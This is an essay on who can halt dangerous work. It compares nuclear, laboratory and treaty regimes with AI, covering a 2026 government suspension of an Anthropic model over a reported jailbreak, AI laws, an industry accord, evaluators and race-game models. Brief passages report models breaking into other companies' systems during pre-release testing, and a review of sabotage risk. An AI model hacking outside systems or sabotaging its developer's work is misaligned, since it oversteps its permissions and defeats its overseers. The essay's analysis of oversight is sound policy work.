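The US industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO examines each plant with teams that include staff from other companies, grades it, and reports confidentially to the operating company's chief executive. The grades affect what the company pays the industry's mutual insurer, so a badly run plant can cost its owner money even without an accident.

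Owners accept this partly because they fear that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after that predicament. He interviewed well over a hundred people and concluded that INPO had done much to transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling.

INPO could be blunter than a government agency. Its president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The group's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* quotes him warning the company that nothing would improve until the person he was addressing admitted the need for "real change". A chief executive would find it harder to ignore someone who speaks for all the other owners than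 a regulator who has never run a reactor.

But INPO cannot take away a licence. It had existed for about eight years when the NRC closed Peach Bottom, and for more than two decades when the hole appeared at Davis-Besse. Its record therefore shows what private pressure can achieve when backed by a regulator, but gives little evidence of what it would achieve alone. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders also can't tell how often it missed a problem or failed to get one fixed.

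Insurance can give a company new reasons to slant the facts. In 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a study for a dispute with its insurer, but only because the NRC had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant. According to an NRC account, the study concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than FirstEnergy's earlier reports to the NRC had suggested.

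### Laboratories

A US laboratory that holds any agent on the federal select agent list must register with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shares responsibility for registration with the Department of Agriculture, can suspend a laboratory's registration. This power is much like the NRC's, and it extends to laboratories run by other parts of the government.

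The CDC used this power in July 2019 against the US Army's main infectious disease institute, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. CDC inspectors had found that the institute's system for decontaminating waste water was inadequate and that staff were not following some safety procedures. Nobody was known to have fallen ill, but the CDC acted because precautions had broken down, as the regulator had at Peach Bottom. The CDC allowed some of the work to resume that November and the rest the following spring.

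In April 2025, NIH stopped all research at a neighbouring laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility, also at Fort Detrick, and said that problems with contract staff had damaged the facility's safety culture. This halt was different because NIH was acting as the laboratory's owner. An owner can stop work at once, on whatever evidence it finds convincing, without having to prove a violation, and can restart on whatever terms it likes. An AI company is in the same position when it pauses its own model.

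### Treaties

The IAEA has much less power over a country than the NRC has over a power company. Its inspectors can report what they find, and its board of member states can declare that a country has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but neither can order the country to shut down a centrifuge. Only the Security Council can impose a binding halt, and any of its five permanent members can veto one.

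The 2015 Iran deal was designed so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not stop sanctions from returning. The deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran, but if any other party complained of a serious breach, the Council would have 30 days to pass a resolution keeping them lifted. Otherwise, they would return automatically. A veto could block only that resolution, so Russia or China could not use one to protect Iran.

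Even so, the response came six years after Iran's first open breaches in 2019, which followed the United States' restoration of its own sanctions. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit and close to weapon grade. It also restricted inspections, and in 2022 it removed some of the IAEA's cameras. Iran continued despite the agency's reports on these actions.

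On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The main reason was that Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites, a separate matter from the caps. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany invoked the sanctions mechanism in August, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China said the move had no legal force.

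The bombing interrupted Iran's enrichment, which the IAEA's reports had not done, but it also made the country's nuclear material harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites. They could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### The NRC's independence since 2025

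The NRC's power to close a plant is useful only if its officials are willing to use it. Its commissioners serve fixed terms, which are meant to let them make unpopular decisions. President Trump has weakened that protection. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their important new rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason.

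The order has influenced the agency's day-to-day priorities. During a lapse in government funding, the NRC announced on its *News and Correspondence for 2005* page that it had ceased normal operations but would continue critical health and safety work and "essential progress" on activities that included those in Executive Order 14300.

In May 2026 the NRC also changed how it screens the problems that inspectors report, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A plant normally moves through the five columns because of what inspectors find, so the rules for which problems count as findings also affect how soon the NRC steps in.

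The formal power to halt remains in place despite all this. The May 2026 manual still requires a shutdown order for unacceptable performance, and in July the rule on safety limits still barred a restart without the NRC's permission. The risk more likely lies in cases like Davis-Besse, where the evidence is incomplete and an official has to choose between issuing an order that will anger a company and accepting a compromise that won't. In 2001 the NRC staff chose the compromise even though their commissioners were secure in their jobs.

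### What made halts stick

The US operators obeyed because they could have lost their licences. Philadelphia Electric and FirstEnergy each spent hundreds of millions of dollars meeting the NRC's conditions, since a power company can't sell electricity from a reactor it isn't allowed to run. The CDC has the same power over laboratories because they need its registration. Iran didn't need a licence from anyone to enrich uranium, so it could choose to continue and accept the sanctions.

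Inspectors on site also helped, but only to a limited extent. GAO reports that the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen boric acid on the reactor lid and clogging the air monitors, but did not realise what it meant or fully report it. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. At Peach Bottom, a tip prompted action after an inspector's own sighting had not. Inspectors need to recognise warning signs and have somebody to report them to, and regulators also need to hear from plant workers.

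Applying the same rule to every owner also mattered. The NRC sent its 2001 bulletin to all operators of that type of reactor, and most of those at high risk inspected on time, at their own expense. FirstEnergy could not complain that the NRC had singled it out, or that obeying would put it behind rivals who were free to ignore the request. It had to ask for an exception, which the NRC granted, and explain why its reactor was safer than six others of the same design that had all turned out to have cracks.

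## Who can order a halt to AI work

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model offline for the first time. It had no law written for that purpose, so it used export controls, which are meant to keep foreigners from getting sensitive goods and technology.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A smaller group of customers could use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. The safeguards mattered because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

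At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the suspension covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

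The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular technology. In 2022 it used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Giving a foreigner in California access to controlled technology also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The directive was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

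These decisions are also hard to fight in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of them from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could have tried a constitutional claim, but negotiation was likely to be faster.

Because the halt relied on export law, it applied to users according to their nationality, not the risk they posed. The directive covered a British hospital defending its network and the foreign staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but not a criminal with an American passport. The model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which systems call the restricted models. If AI companies also identify which of their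 users are foreign nationals, a future order of this kind might leave a dangerous model available to every verified American.

The directive also did not restrict training. As Anthropic described it, the company could keep building the next model, though its foreign employees could not use these two models.

### How good was the evidence?

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

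Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before launch, outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

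All of this comes from the company that received the orders, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share, but the public case was thin. By contrast, the NRC spent a week confirming its tip about Peach Bottom before it closed the reactor, and it could then say what the operators had done wrong.

Anthropic also objected more broadly to the threshold. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow holes, so a rule allowing a recall over one such hole "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That seems right if the rule was that strict. Anthropic's other argument was that rival models could do the same thing. This is a good reason to think that the jailbreak added little danger, but as a general rule it would let every company point to the others, and no regulator could recall any of their models until one was clearly ahead.

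Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The company had called Mythos too dangerous to release broadly, then sold a version that depended on safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect officials to believe it eventually. The criticism has some merit, but a company shouldn't be worse off for describing a risk honestly, because companies will publish fewer warnings if warnings lead to recalls.

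### The restart

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. In exchange, the company agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, help write standards for later models, and look for security risks and deal with them, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these commitments was a test that Fable had to pass. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made. But users noticed that Fable now handed some routine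 work, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The same department had therefore ordered the halt, judged the evidence and set the terms for ending it. The NRC also does all three, but at Davis-Besse it worked from a written checklist. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and its rivals could not learn from the episode what would get their own models recalled.

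Those rivals faced no export controls, and customers who lost Fable could move to GPT-5.5 the same evening. But OpenAI did feel some pressure, having just watched its main competitor lose its best product overnight. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers. OpenAI did so, although the request was not an order.

### The federal testing order

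Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before public release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order covers only models headed for release, not training or models that a company keeps for its own staff. It gives the government no power to refuse a release.

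Officials were already testing some models by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. But when Fable launched, a week after Trump signed the order, the government had not worked out the details of the new scheme. It settled them with the leading companies in early August and kept them private, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

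The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order and the export controls together amount to a licensing system. A company can decline the review, but it knows what happened to Anthropic, so on this view the programme is voluntary in name only. The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 fits it. Still, a threat that depends on the administration's mood is a poor substitute for a licence, because it can stop a harmless model and may let a favoured company release a dangerous one.

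### What the standing laws allow

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

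To gather evidence first, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or through independent experts, and fine a provider that refuses access. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a model. Before requiring anything, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This process gives the company a fairer hearing than Anthropic got in June, and would probably take far longer than an evening.

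The Act is weaker before a model is released. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as use, so the Commission can ask questions about training. But the Commission's strongest power, its control over availability, applies only to models on the European market. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research could remain largely outside the Act's reach.

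California's SB 53 covers more of a company's internal activity but gives the state no power to halt it. Large developers must address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, including one that ignores its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to Kahn, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about a millionth of the company's value.

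New York came closer to creating a real halt in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

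| Power | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must assess risks; no express power to stop it | Largely outside if purely internal | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California's SB 53 | No power to stop it | Must assess and report risks | No power to stop it; fines for breaking the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No power to stop it | Duties much like California's | No power to stop it; fines for breaking the law |
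| US testing order, June 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary early access; no power to refuse |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Not stopped | Barred foreign employees | Barred foreign users |

None of these powers would let an official stop a training run because a model looked dangerous. A power over release would not have prevented some of the worst incidents of 2026, in which models broke into other companies' systems during testing before release.

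### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

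1. Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

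The Accord covers training, which most of the laws above barely touch. But none of its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a power to stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls, and the board committee must ensure that problems get fixed. The committee comes closest to having that power, because it could reasonably insist on a delay until the fixes are made. A company that refused to delay would break no law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

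The signatories read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei's reading is consistent with the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

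The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. By 31 December they will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards for them to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company writes its own standards and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

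Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A proposal for a federal halt power could come out of that work.

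### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with long-term access like an employee's, who can read internal discussions, watch training runs and question researchers before decisions are final. An auditor who visits once a year will miss most of what happens inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to the idea of embedded evaluators in September 2026. The nearest equivalent in nuclear power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector, who works at the plant but answers to the regulator.

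METR, the evaluation group that helped invent conditional pauses, has already done a more limited version of the job. In 2025 it read an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, then published a review that agreed the risk was very low but criticized some of the reasoning. Readers learned more from the review than from the company's report alone, because METR had seen the redacted parts. But customers were already using the models whose risk METR reviewed, and METR had no authority to withdraw them.

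Access lets an evaluator embedded at an AI company report a problem, but stopping work requires separate authority. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can't shut down a reactor either, but the agency that receives the inspector's report can. The embedded evaluator reports to managers, the board, and perhaps the public, none of whom has to act.

The simplest fix would be to attach a rule to the evaluator's report. A company could promise not to release a model while a serious objection stands, or to let only its board committee overrule the objection, and only in writing. Evaluators would then have something close to the power to halt a release, without issuing orders. They would also face much more pressure, because a company that pays its evaluator and can end the arrangement will prefer one who rarely objects. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they at least work under professional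 standards and can lose their licences.

### Who can say stop inside a company

OpenAI has the most explicit internal veto. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California on the powers of its Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. That puts it above the leadership team that approved GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, though its stated power to halt again extends only to releases.

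Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees can't order a halt to a training run, but they can elect or replace directors to bring one about, which takes time. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Accord's independent committees will have a harder time at some other signatories. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control most of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. Directors at these companies can be independent of management and still owe their seats to the founders.

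OpenAI's history suggests that a board's formal power can fail when the rest of the company opposes its use. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the dispute was not over a particular model, a committee considering a long halt at any AI company would also have to reckon with staff who hold valuable shares and could have jobs at a rival within days.

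### Should an outsider have a veto?

The best reason for an outside veto is that the people who decide inside a company would lose most from a halt. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought a listing would make such decisions harder. Anthropic was preparing its own listing at the time.

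Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, cites the US government's classified intelligence and its expertise in nuclear, biological and chemical defence. A company can test whether its model helps with a weapon, but it may not know who is trying to build one. Even Anthropic, in its statement protesting against the June directive, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

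The Fable order had none of those qualities, and the events before it give more reason to worry about arbitrary use. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. After the June order, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, told his followers he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". An outside veto has gone badly wrong if informed observers can't tell which of those it is. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the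 Accord.

Weak expertise is a more ordinary problem. The government's main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. An agency that can't run its own tests has to rely on whoever brings it evidence, as the NRC relied on FirstEnergy. In June, the evidence reportedly came from another technology company.

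Another risk is capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The largest developers negotiated the August testing scheme in private, and smaller ones complained that they couldn't see the rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the rules, in a letter released by ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic got Fable back partly by agreeing to help write standards for future models, and the Accord's signatories will meet regularly to do the same. OpenAI released its blueprint in the week that Altman met congressional leaders and a bipartisan draft bill was circulating, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Regulators need the companies' knowledge, but the six largest developers are unlikely to write a standard that any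 of them would fail.

The objections about arbitrary use and secrecy mostly concern how the government acted in June, and a law could meet them if it required a published threshold, written reasons, an independent technical review and a right of appeal. But these steps take time, and a model that really was helping someone attack a power grid could do a great deal of harm during a hearing. Courts deal with a similar problem through temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable offline on the evening of 12 June, and would have had until 26 June to justify the order to a judge.

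## Does competition make a unilateral pause promise empty?

Since officials have no legal power to halt training, that kind of pause depends for now on a company keeping its own promise. Critics argue that competition makes such a promise empty. Their argument has four premises:

1. Pausing costs a company its lead.
2. Its rivals will not stop.
3. When one company stops alone, the overall risk barely falls.
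4. No penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the cost of keeping it.

If all four are true, a company that reaches its own tripwire does better by carrying on, and everyone can see that in advance. Some people at the companies largely agree. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies seem to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but when both refuse, both are worse off than if they had cooperated.

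### A two-company game

A small game shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are only illustrative. Two equal companies compete for a prize of 100 in future profits. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and cost each company another 100. Each company chooses to race or pause without knowing the other's choice, and its expected payoff is

payoff = (1 − risk) × share of the prize − risk × cost of a catastrophe.

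| Choices | Share of prize | Risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50 each | 20% | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100 = 20 each |
| Both pause | 50 each | 5% | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5 each |
| One pauses: the pauser | 10 | 18% | 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −9.8 |
| One pauses: its rival | 90 | 18% | 0.82 × 90 − 0.18 × 100 = 55.8 |

If the rival races, a company gets 20 by racing and −9.8 by pausing. If the rival pauses, it gets 55.8 by racing and 42.5 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 20 each, although each would get 42.5 if both paused.

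A penalty can change this. Suppose both companies have promised to pause and somebody catches a breach half the time. A company that breaks a mutual pause gains 55.8 − 42.5 = 13.3, so the penalty has to be at least 13.3 ÷ 0.5 = 26.6 to cancel the gain. That penalty is enough only if each company expects the other to pause. A company that expects its rival to race loses 20 − (−9.8) = 29.8 by pausing, so the penalty has to reach 29.8 ÷ 0.5 = 59.6 before pausing is best whatever the rival does. A unilateral promise therefore needs more than twice the penalty of a mutual one, because it is supposed to hold even when the rival races.

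### If a catastrophe costs more

Now raise the cost of a catastrophe from 100 to 500 and leave everything else alone.

| Choices | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both race | 40 − 100 = −60 each |
| Both pause | 47.5 − 25 = 22.5 each |
| One pauses: the pauser | 8.2 − 90 = −81.8 |
| One pauses: its rival | 73.8 − 90 = −16.2 |

If its rival pauses, a company now does better by pausing too (22.5) than by racing (−16.2), so a mutual pause is stable without any penalty. Mutual racing is also stable, because a company whose rival races gets −60 by racing and −81.8 by pausing. Each company therefore needs assurance that the other will stop more than it needs a threat of punishment. It doesn't need certainty, because pausing gains 38.7 over racing if the rival pauses and loses 21.8 if the rival races. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing has the higher expected payoff when 38.7 × q exceeds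 21.8 × (1 − q), or when q is above 36 percent.

With these risks, a mutual pause becomes stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 202. Above about 1,590, a company would pause even if it knew that its rival was racing.

The realistic number depends on whose losses count. A company with limited liability can't lose more than it owns, so a manager who cared only about shareholders' money would add little or nothing for the catastrophe beyond the lost prize. Even a loss of 100 assumes some concern for other people or for the manager's own life. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who believes that ought to be playing the second game, but might still doubt that his rivals are.

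Whether a company benefits from binding itself also depends on which of the two games it is playing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can strengthen a negotiator, because the other side then has to adapt. In the first game, a company that visibly and irreversibly commits to pausing only helps its rival, whose best reply is to race and collect 55.8. In the second, the rival's best reply is to pause as well, and both get 22.5. A unilateral pause would then be a good move, but only if it is binding, and a company can rewrite its own safety framework.

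### What other race models add

The game has only two companies, which start level and choose once between a complete pause and none. It also excludes losses to anyone outside the companies. Economists and philosophers have built models that drop some of these simplifications, and have reached different conclusions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The winner is the team with the highest score, which is roughly its capability minus its safety. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

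Suppose two teams both know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − 0.3. Doing so is worth about s − 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore hold back as long as s is no more than 0.3 ÷ e. If enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), the leader can choose safety of at most 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to race, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, that limit rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A bigger lead has the same effect as less enmity. This is a problem for the first premise, in which a lead is only something to lose, because a lead also lets a team be more cautious.

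According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, danger increases with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about the other teams. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, slowing down together gets harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The two results are compatible because the effect of information depends on the time frame. In a single race, knowing that a rival is close encourages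 a team to cut corners, but over a long race, information lets a firm respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh find three cases. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither firm would want to leave alone. When it is high, only pacing is. In between, either can happen, as in the game with a cost of 500. The simplest version of the model, with a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, gives a useful rule of thumb. Two level firms both do better by pacing than by racing if

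hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed, and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race. If racing makes profits grow by 30 percent a year and safety moves at half of full speed, the hazard has to exceed 15 percent a year. That is a frightening level of risk to need before profit alone recommends restraint. On the other hand, the firms in this model care about nothing except profit, and they may still slow down.

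A leader can also stop alone in the model's pacing equilibrium. It races to a chosen distance above safety, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. It can risk stopping because the rival will slow down too once they are level.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, firms race however large the catastrophe is, because each suffers it no matter who causes it, so the loss cancels out of the decision. The two-company game gives the same result if the risk is fixed at 20 percent whatever either company does. Against a racing rival, racing then beats pausing by 0.80 × (50 − 10) = 32, however large the loss from a catastrophe. The dispute is therefore about the third premise, that one company's choice hardly changes the risk.

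### Does pausing cost the lead?

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on the first premise, because the company had to publish them before it listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company had taken in $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a few months with a weaker product were enough to hurt Anthropic's growth, even without a pause.

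The company has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, and some payments run to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so equals ten years of revenue. The company needs to keep growing to meet these commitments, and it pays for much of the hardware whether or not it trains models on it.

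The obvious objection is that a company can keep selling its current model while it pauses training of the next one. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover its operating expenses of $17.5 billion a quarter for about two years with no revenue. In cash terms, a halt of a few months looks affordable.

There is weak evidence that holding back a model can be good for business. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, after rising 58 percent in March. But most of that rise came before the announcement. Anthropic also gave the model to selected partners and kept building the next one, so this was not the kind of pause discussed here.

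The better reply to the objection is that a pausing company would lose ground to its rivals, not run short of cash. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A pause at the AI-research tripwire would stop that work. The first premise is therefore weak for a brief halt and strong for a long one, and it is strongest at the AI-research tripwire, where many people would most want a halt.

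### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion. When trading began on 19 November, the shares opened 34 percent above the IPO price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion before the shares fell back (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

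Investors react immediately and publicly to any decision by a listed company to slow down. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in September, after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development, and he thinks the market's reaction is a strong incentive against restraint, even for people who sincerely want it. Many ordinary staff own shares, so they have this incentive too.

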